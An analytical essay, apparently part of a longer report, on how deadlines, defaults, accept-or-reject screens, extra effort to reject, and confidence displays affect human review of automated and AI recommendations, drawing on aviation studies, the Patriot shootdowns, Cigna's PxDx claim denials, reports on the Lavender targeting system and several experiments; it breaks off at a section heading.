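Outside the laboratory, whoever designs the system or runs the workplace sets the deadline and decides what happens when it passes. In the luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, a bag counted as safe if time ran out. Any real system with a deadline also needs a default, and the choice of default determines which kind of error can occur when nobody answers.

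### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose a hospital's security software detects an intruder on one of its computers and proposes disconnecting the machine. An engineer has two minutes to respond. If the engineer doesn't answer in time, the computer stays connected under an approval prompt, but the software disconnects it under a veto window.

| If nobody answers | The alarm is right | The alarm is false |
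|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The intruder stays connected | The computer keeps working |
| Veto window | The intruder loses access | Staff lose a computer they need |

If the engineer misses 200 of every 1,000 alarms and 90% of alarms are right, an approval prompt leaves 180 intruders connected, while a veto window wrongly disconnects 20 computers. If only 10% of alarms are right, the approval prompt leaves 20 intruders connected and the veto window wrongly disconnects 180 computers.

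This assumes that the engineer misses the same number of alarms under either arrangement and decides well when they do answer. Studies of pilots give reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Consent without understanding

Aviation researchers call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

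The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots finding it hard to predict what it would do next. A pilot's approval of an instruction is weak evidence that the pilot understands everything the aircraft will do as a result.

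In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred automation that asks for consent before acting over automation that acts unless they veto it, mostly because asking kept them in control. They leaned more towards veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. However, a veto is no easier to use well if the pilot can't see what the automation is about to do.

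The two arrangements can also produce different results when one person supervises several machines. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared them in a task where one operator controlled simulated drones and looked for targets. Operators did clearly better when the automation needed their consent than when it acted unless they objected. They also did better with consent than with manual control. Being asked may have kept them aware of what each drone was doing, although each extra drone also adds requests to answer.

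In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants matched missiles to missions under time requirements that tightened towards the end. As time pressure rose, they used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. This is not evidence of over-reliance, because people can use automation more often without checking its output less.

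### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this worked in practice, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

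The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it, so waiting would have helped even if the crew had nothing more to think about.

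The short deadline was only one of many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identification, and its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US investigation found no negligence by the crew.

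It's also unclear whether this was a veto window. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. On that account, the crew that shot down the Tornado gave a hurried approval.

The second case is a better example of a failed veto. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. In April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

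The director meant the order only as preparation, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The Washington Post (2004) reported the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Agreement among several people provides little protection if the same false track misleads them all.

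The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With that many flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying a friendly aircraft could lead to a shootdown. The board recommended giving operators more control.

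Hawley thinks more control would not be enough by itself, because people are poor at watching a system for hours and then intervening within a minute. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns to years of decisions about design, training and staffing. The Army had drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions, so even with a longer countdown, crews might have been just as willing to trust the system.

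### Quotas as deadlines

A workplace can impose a deadline without putting a countdown on the screen. A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds per case. Unlike a timer, a quota lets the reviewer spend ten minutes on a hard case, but 20 such cases would leave only 44 seconds for each of the other 380. A quota can also create an unofficial default, because a reviewer who is falling behind has a reason to choose whichever answer takes the least work.

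In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses for some claims. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, one of Cigna's doctors signs the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds.

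One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A doctor doing only this full-time would have had about ten seconds per claim, so the criticism of these reviews doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure being exact.

PxDx also reversed the default for many small claims. Cigna had previously paid them without checking, because a review cost more than the bill, but bulk denials made refusing them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had once paid, and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 per claim.

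Patients had a window in which to appeal, and if they did nothing, the denial stood. One company document estimated that only 5% would appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, kept appealing after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna rejects this account of PxDx. It describes the system as simple code-matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but Alan Muney, the former executive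 whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews those claims.

The 94% figure doesn't settle that dispute, because doctors sign only the denials. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but we can't work out how many from the review times. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals to authorise treatment in advance, which are a different kind of denial. Even if PxDx appeals succeeded as often, the same rate would not apply to all 300,000 denials, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases.

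Cigna's doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Debby Day, a former reviewer, described the pressure for speed more generally in another ProPublica investigation, Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." If denying a claim is quicker than approving it, a speed target pressures doctors to deny, even if nobody rewards denials directly.

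Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims. According to Courthouse News, the judge let at least some of the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duties by not having a medical director evaluate whether their care was necessary. At that stage, the judge was deciding whether the allegations could support a case, not whether they were true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

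### Twenty seconds for each target

A demand for more decisions can have far worse consequences in war. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) reported that an Israeli military AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or examining the underlying intelligence. One source said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

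The magazine also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews writes that the army approved its extensive use after checking a random sample and finding the system 90% accurate. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be there by mistake. Checking their sex would catch only the women among them, even if the reviewer spent 20 minutes on each check.

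The Israeli military (IDF) disputed the report in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and its procedures require them to assess the expected civilian harm individually. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

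The two accounts differ most over what happened after Lavender marked someone, which *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) treats as the open question. Twenty seconds might have been enough for a last confirmation if analysts had already investigated the target thoroughly, but otherwise it was most of the human review. The directives show what the military required of analysts, but not whether they had time to do it or did it consistently.

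*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to supply more targets. The +972 investigation cites a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, who saw people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, a view that gives a commander little reason to allow long reviews.

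A later New York Times investigation supports part of this account. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the Times interviewed more than 100 people and found that the military had relaxed rules meant to limit civilian casualties and struck targets on the basis of less intelligence than in previous conflicts. These findings make a hurried review more plausible, but they don't confirm how long reviewers spent on each person Lavender marked.

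### What review times can prove

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but an average of 1.2 seconds can hide large differences between reviews. A doctor who spent 100 seconds on each of ten claims and a fifth of a second on each of another 990 would also average about 1.2 seconds, and 99% of the claims would not have had a real review.

A quick decision may still be right, because software may have matched the codes correctly or another person may have checked the case earlier. A reviewer can also leave a case open while doing something else, so a long time doesn't prove careful review. The Patriot crew could not have found the missing identification codes by looking at the same screen for longer.

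Independent experts would have to review a random sample of decisions, using the evidence available at the time, to find out how many were wrong. Suppose doctors reread 400 of Cigna's 300,000 denied claims and found that 20 should have been paid. That would suggest an error rate of about 5%, or 15,000 claims, give or take roughly two percentage points. If the doctors found no errors, Cigna's original reviews would still have been cursory, but the case that they harmed patients would be much weaker.

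### Choosing a default

A system should act when nobody answers only if

q × D > (1 − q) × L

where q is the chance that an unanswered proposal is right, D is the loss from failing to take a right action in time, and L is the loss from taking a wrong one. If 90% of the hospital's unanswered alarms are right, disconnecting the computer is the better default unless a needless disconnection does more than nine times as much harm as leaving an intruder connected. It might, if the computer monitors patients in intensive care.

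The hospital should estimate q from unanswered cases where possible, since they may differ from answered ones. Engineers may miss more alarms during a real attack, when many arrive at once, or at night, when routine maintenance sets off false ones. Recording a timeout as "no answer", rather than as an approval or a refusal, would let the hospital find out which pattern holds.

For most deletions and payments, a delay does little harm and a mistake can do a lot, so doing nothing is the safer default. Small insurance claims are different because doing nothing could leave a patient with the bill. When Cigna paid such claims without review, unnecessary tests cost it some money, but patients didn't have to appeal to get legitimate claims paid.

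Designers can sometimes choose a less drastic action for when time runs out. The hospital's software could block the computer's internet connection but keep its access to patient records, then call a second engineer. The Patriot standby arrangement was a similar compromise. It failed because the same order both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire. Such a compromise needs a separate, unmistakable command for the irreversible step.

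In missile defence, refusing to act can also be deadly. MIT OpenCourseWare gives flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile, and Hawley argues that a large salvo could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He supports a high degree of automation against such salvos, but not for ordinary air defence in crowded skies. The same system may therefore need different defaults depending on how many of the objects on its radar are likely to be hostile.

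After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could often have arrived before a unit received permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the rule was never tested against one.

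## Does an accept-or-reject choice weaken scrutiny?

Accept-or-reject screens may weaken scrutiny, but the evidence is clearer for two features that often come with them. Many screens show a recommended action without the facts behind it, and many make rejecting more work than accepting. A designer could change either feature and keep the two buttons, so it helps to consider what reviewers see separately from how they can answer.

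### Showing the problem or the response

Ice can make an aircraft's wings stall, or lose lift. It can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two stalls call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who gets the location wrong can make a stall worse. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows the pilot what to do.

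Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two displays in a flight simulator. Nine of the 27 commercial pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice on the wings or tailplane. The displays were right 70% of the time.

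Pilots who got accurate information from a status or command display handled icing better than pilots without an aid. When the information was wrong, they did worse than those without one, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Inaccurate information from the aid raised the stall rate from 30% without an aid to 89%, while accurate information lowered it to 18%. At those rates, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one. These estimates are rough because there were so few pilots.

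Command displays may do more harm because they leave the pilot less to check. A pilot who sees "ice on the tailplane" still has to decide what to do, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with ice there. But that takes time, and when a pilot has only seconds to respond to a stall, a command that is usually right may be better than a description.

Pilots in both groups could ignore the display and fly as they liked, so the difference came from what they saw, not which answers they could give. An approval prompt could also show more of the situation without adding a button. For example, before an agent deletes a folder, the prompt could show that the folder holds 4,000 files and that someone changed one of them this morning. Tim Miller's evaluative AI goes further and leaves out the recommendation.

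### Accepting a proposal you know is wrong

Limiting people to yes or no can lead to wrong acceptances even when they check everything carefully. If rejecting a proposal is final, a sensible reviewer will accept anything better than the result of rejecting it. For a proposal that is a single number, the reviewer accepts when

|proposal − best answer| < |result of rejecting − best answer|

Suppose a company owes a customer £100, an AI agent proposes a refund of £180, and rejecting the proposal means the customer gets nothing. A reviewer who knows the right amount may still accept, because paying £80 too much is closer to correct than paying £100 too little. If overpaying and underpaying are equally bad, the reviewer should accept any refund up to £200. The log would record a wrong acceptance, which the company could have prevented by letting the reviewer change the amount, but not by having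 the reviewer check more carefully.

The problem is smaller when an agent tries again after its proposal is rejected, as Claude Code does, but this takes another round, and the new proposal may contain a different mistake.

The UK Home Office may have a more serious version of this problem. Its staff use software to review whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), a campaign group's summary of its own legal complaint, reviewers can only accept or reject the software's recommendation. The recommendation is typically to keep the ankle tag or switch the person to a tracking device they carry. If that account is right, a reviewer who thinks neither device is justified has no option that records that view.

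Letting people change a recommendation has its own risks. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues could enter any percentage, but they still relied heavily on the AI's figure. People can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If an AI is right 95% of the time and reviewers fix half of its errors, they gain 2.5 correct answers per 100. Wrongly changing about 2.6% of the AI's correct answers would cancel that gain.

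### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether advice is right may need a way to decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely used that option once an AI had given them an answer (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also see an AI's answer, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions the model got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for not answering.

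| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, with payment | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, payment reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% |
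| 4: shown automatically, payment reminder at each question | 39% | 7% |

With no payment for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone. People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, their average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

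Under the payment rule, answering made sense only for people who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the averages in experiment 3, people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 36 cents. The payments made people with access to the AI ask for its answer less often and get more questions right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

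Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone used to leading AI models had good reason to expect a right answer. When the researchers tried the questions on several of those models, all of them failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

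All the participants could decline, so the experiments don't show the effect of adding that option to a screen with only two buttons, though they suggest that many people wouldn't use it. It might work better to ask people, before they see the advice, whether they know enough to decide. Once the advice appears, though, they could still feel drawn to decide anyway.

Declining is also more useful for some decisions than others. Suppose a reviewer can pass a case to a colleague who will decide it correctly, at a cost of k. If accepting a wrong proposal costs L and rejecting a right one costs R, passing the case on can be the best choice only when

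k < (L × R) ÷ (L + R)

If a command could do $5,000 of damage but refusing it needlessly costs only $1, asking the colleague is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $1, so the reviewer might as well refuse. If the decision is about someone's benefits and either mistake costs $5,000, asking could be worthwhile at any cost up to $2,500. An "I can't tell" button would therefore add little to many command prompts, but could help a lot when both mistakes are serious.

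### Choosing among several answers

Some drug alerts have long offered more than two choices. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes a system that warned primary-care doctors when a prescription might cause any of five harmful effects, such as kidney or liver damage. The doctor could continue with the prescription, change it, stop it or order more laboratory tests.

The option to order tests lets an uncertain doctor get the missing information from the same screen. A coding agent could have a similar button that opens the script behind `npm test`, which would make it easier for the programmer to check the script without having to refuse. But adding answers does not necessarily make refusal easier, since three of the four answers to the `npm test` prompt are versions of yes.

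An AI can also offer several recommendations for a person to choose from. Suppose its first choice is right 80% of the time, and its top three include the right answer 95% of the time. Choosing from the three beats always accepting the first choice only if people pick the right answer more than 84% of the time when it is listed. If they often choose a plausible wrong option instead, a single recommendation may work better.

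A list of options can also leave out the best one. If an AI lists three ways to delete a folder, a reviewer may compare them carefully and choose the safest without considering whether to keep the folder.

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues supports showing people evidence about the alternatives. It does not show whether a wider choice of answers helps, because every group chose from the same three prices.

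### When refusing takes more work

Two buttons can look equal on the screen and still lead to different amounts of work. If a click on "accept" finishes the case but a click on "reject" opens a form, the reviewer has a reason to accept when unsure. A simple rule shows how large that reason is. The reviewer rejects when

w > (R + e) ÷ (L + R)

where w is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, e is the extra effort of rejecting, and L and R are what the reviewer personally loses by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting right advice. If both mistakes cost the reviewer £10 and rejecting takes no extra effort, they should reject whenever they think the advice is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes £2 worth of extra effort, they should reject only when they are at least 60% sure that it is wrong.

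On this account, the accept-or-reject form makes reviewers less willing to reject advice but doesn't change how well they can judge it. If so, they would reject both wrong and right advice less often.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found both effects in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked figures attributed to an AI against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as correct or incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right figure when they marked one incorrect. The researchers had written all the figures and scored each person on seven of them, four wrong and three right.

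People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the other parts of the experiment.

Accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors, if wrong rejections fall by more than wrong acceptances rise. For example, if people accepted 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures, they would have to reject about 9 points fewer of the right ones to gain 2 points of accuracy.

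If the same changes occurred at an approval prompt, then among 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, they would let through 0.3 more dangerous commands on average and avoid about 89 needless refusals. The extra step would be worth having unless a dangerous command did more than about 300 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A command that could erase a company's database could easily do that much harm.

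Having to find the right figure may also have helped people notice their own mistakes. Someone who thought the AI had used the wrong row would have to look for the right one, and might discover that the AI had been correct. If so, this step worked partly as a forcing function, but only for people about to reject the AI's recommendation.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each answer is correct and another group fix the answers the first group rejects. People in the first group could then not save themselves work by accepting a wrong answer. This arrangement would take more work overall when errors are common, because two people would have to read the same table.

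The type of error mattered much more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. Making accepting and rejecting take equal effort would do little to help someone who doesn't understand the subject well enough to see the mistake.

Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because the amount was small and some participants thought they had no chance of winning it.

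Both groups in this experiment chose between "correct" and "incorrect", so the results concern unequal effort, not the effect of having only two answers. The participants were online workers with nothing at stake in the companies' figures. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to write a justification for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

### Giving reasons only for rejections

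The Home Office appears to have built that kind of requirement into another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC suggests which immigration case an official should work on and what action to consider. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group based these claims on documents it obtained through freedom of information requests.

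Privacy International argues that these features push officials towards accepting, especially when they face targets and backlogs. In its later complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the group calls the features "design nudges". It says IPIC's recommendations inform decisions as serious as detention and removal from the country.

In a dispute over whether it could keep parts of the documents secret, the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The department said IPIC only helps officials decide which cases to prioritise and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application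 or bail.

The Commissioner accepted this description of the tool. But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold information, and the Commissioner did not test how carefully officials reviewed recommendations.

The Home Office's point about the casework system means that accepting a recommendation also takes work, because the official has to enter the action elsewhere. Rejecting one requires a written reason, and it isn't clear from the two accounts which takes longer. Entering the action also gives the official another chance to spot a mistake, though an official who has already accepted the recommendation may simply copy the action across.

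The longer period for changing a rejection makes a wrong one easier to undo, which might make officials more willing to reject recommendations. But a wrong acceptance may do more harm to the person concerned, so there is a good case for giving officials at least as long to reverse an acceptance.

Requiring reasons for rejection can help the Home Office find where its rules go wrong. It could keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. Encouraging staff to reject recommendations doesn't show that they do so when they should. To find out whether the imbalance does harm, the Home Office could have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of cases without seeing IPIC's recommendations, then count how often officials had accepted recommendations that conflicted with the caseworkers' decisions.

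### Alerts that are hard to override

Hospitals sometimes deliberately make alerts hard to override. A "hard stop" prevents a doctor from continuing with an order, which effectively takes the final decision out of the doctor's hands. A softer alert interrupts the doctor but lets them continue.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing after hospitals or clinics introduced alerts. Most of the studies that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. These results suggest that interrupting a doctor with a warning often helps, even though doctors may dismiss many of the alerts.

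An alert that is too hard to override can delay urgent treatment. One study in the review used an alert that was close to a hard stop, meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the reviewers describe the delays as clinically important.

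The warning was reasonable for most patients, but these four needed an exception. Every extra step that discourages a careless override also slows down a doctor who has a good reason for one. Under the rule for unequal effort, a reviewer won't override even advice they are certain is wrong once the extra effort (e) exceeds the loss from following it (L). A hard stop goes further and removes the option to override.

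Another alert in the review was meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced it. The study may not establish whether the alert caused the rise, but a hospital that measured only how often doctors followed the alert could have missed the increase.

A hospital could let doctors override an urgent alert at once and explain why later. That would preserve a record for review without making the patient wait. It would also weaken the alert, because a doctor in a hurry might describe an ordinary case as urgent. Someone would therefore need to check how often doctors used the exception and why.

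### Plans and single commands

Anthropic's rejection rates for Claude Code, 39% for plans and 3% for single actions, don't by themselves show that single-action prompts discourage people from looking closely.

But users can accept or reject in both cases, so something else about plans must explain at least part of the difference.

One explanation is that a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user would reject any given step 3% of the time, whether it appeared alone or in a plan, and would reject the whole plan if they disliked one step. The chance of rejecting a plan with n steps would be

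1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a plan with 16 steps, that comes to about 39%. Real objections aren't independent, and many plans are shorter. Still, the calculation shows that users could reject plans far more often than single actions without examining each step any more closely.

A programmer may also reject a safe and workable plan because they prefer another way of organising the code, whereas taste matters little in deciding whether to run `npm test`. Rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for a revision, which is easy to do before the agent has started work. People who ask an agent for a plan may also be more likely to want to review one. Users see far fewer plans than permission requests, so repetition could explain some of the gap.

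Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were flawed. If most were fine, the 39% figure would show that users had strong preferences, but not that they were good at finding mistakes.

None of the experiments on displays, abstaining or extra effort isolates the effect of having only two answers. Sarter and Schroeder changed what pilots saw, Marcoccia and colleagues changed whether people had access to AI advice, and Beck and colleagues changed how much work it took to reject a figure. A direct test would show everyone the same commands and vary only the possible answers. One group could answer only "yes" or "no", another could also edit the command, and a third could also pass it to a colleague.

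The researchers would plant a dangerous command in each session. They would also record how often people refused safe commands, since an extra button might just make everyone more cautious. If people with two buttons stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the study would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20%.

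## Do confidence displays help people spot wrong advice?

Confidence displays change how readily people accept AI advice, and in some experiments they help people avoid its mistakes. Without one, an approval prompt looks the same whether the system's confidence is high or low. A confidence score can help a reviewer find errors if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong and the reviewer can do better than the system on low-confidence cases.

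### Calibrated numbers that don't sort

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its results. The table shows how three systems might each do on 100 answers marked "90% sure".

| System | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90 | 10 |
| Overconfident | 70 | 30 |
| Underconfident | 98 | 2 |

Even the well-calibrated system gives a reviewer no help in finding its ten wrong answers, because all 100 carry the same number.

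Suppose two more systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One shows 80% confidence for every answer, while the other shows 90% for 80 of its answers and 40% for the remaining 20.

| Display | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Varying, marked 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Varying, marked 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Both displays are perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check 20 answers would come across about 4 errors with the constant display. With the varying display, the reviewer could check the answers marked 40% and come across 12, though the other 8 errors would still be marked 90%.

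A badly calibrated display can also separate right answers from wrong ones well. If a system showed 99% confidence for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, the 95% would be far too high, but a reviewer who knew the pattern could find every mistake.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers faced this problem with alarms long before language models existed. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and designers usually make it very sensitive so that it misses few emergencies. As a result, it often goes off falsely, and people respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. A likelihood alarm adds at least one level between off and on, such as an amber light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one.

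In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on only four people, who did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. They concluded that the alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily giving them more to attend to.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated how much of each chemical to order while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. Every group's alarm flagged 68 of 100 containers. The ordinary alarm was right 43% of the time. The graded alarm split the same alerts into 16 red ones (88% right) and 52 amber ones (29% right).

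People with the ordinary alarm repaired about 70% of the flagged containers. People with the graded alarm repaired 99% of the red ones and 31% of the amber ones. The graded-alarm group therefore ignored more alerts in total, but most of the alerts they ignored were likely to be false.

Other participants could check a container before deciding. With the ordinary alarm, they checked 92% of alerts. With the graded alarm, they checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones. Both groups made similarly few wrong decisions about containers, and the group with the graded alarm got more of its other work done. However, the check was unusually easy. Participants looked at whether a picture had 15 or 16 green marks, and this always settled the question.

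In a follow-up, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether a fourth level would help. They gave 44 students five seconds to respond to each alert, with no way to check it. The fourth level split the doubtful alerts into 18 that were right half the time and 34 that were right 18% of the time.

The alarm was the only information participants had, so the accuracy of each alarm level and the number of repairs give a rough estimate of how many mistakes they made.

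| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Flagged faults left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| One warning level | 28 of 68 | 10 | 12 |
| Two warning levels | 29 of 68 | 9 | 9 |

Wiczorek and her co-authors found that people made significantly fewer wrong decisions with each level added to the alarm, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the alarms, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a drop from 13 missed faults to 9. Missed faults are usually the more serious error, and the evidence that graded alarms reduce them is weak.

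The students also treated the lowest warning level almost like a green light, acting on only one of its 34 alerts. The researchers suggest that an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. There is also some contrary evidence on workload. In experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that three-level alerts did not offset the harm that a more sensitive alarm did to people's other tasks.

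### Pilots who saw the confidence change

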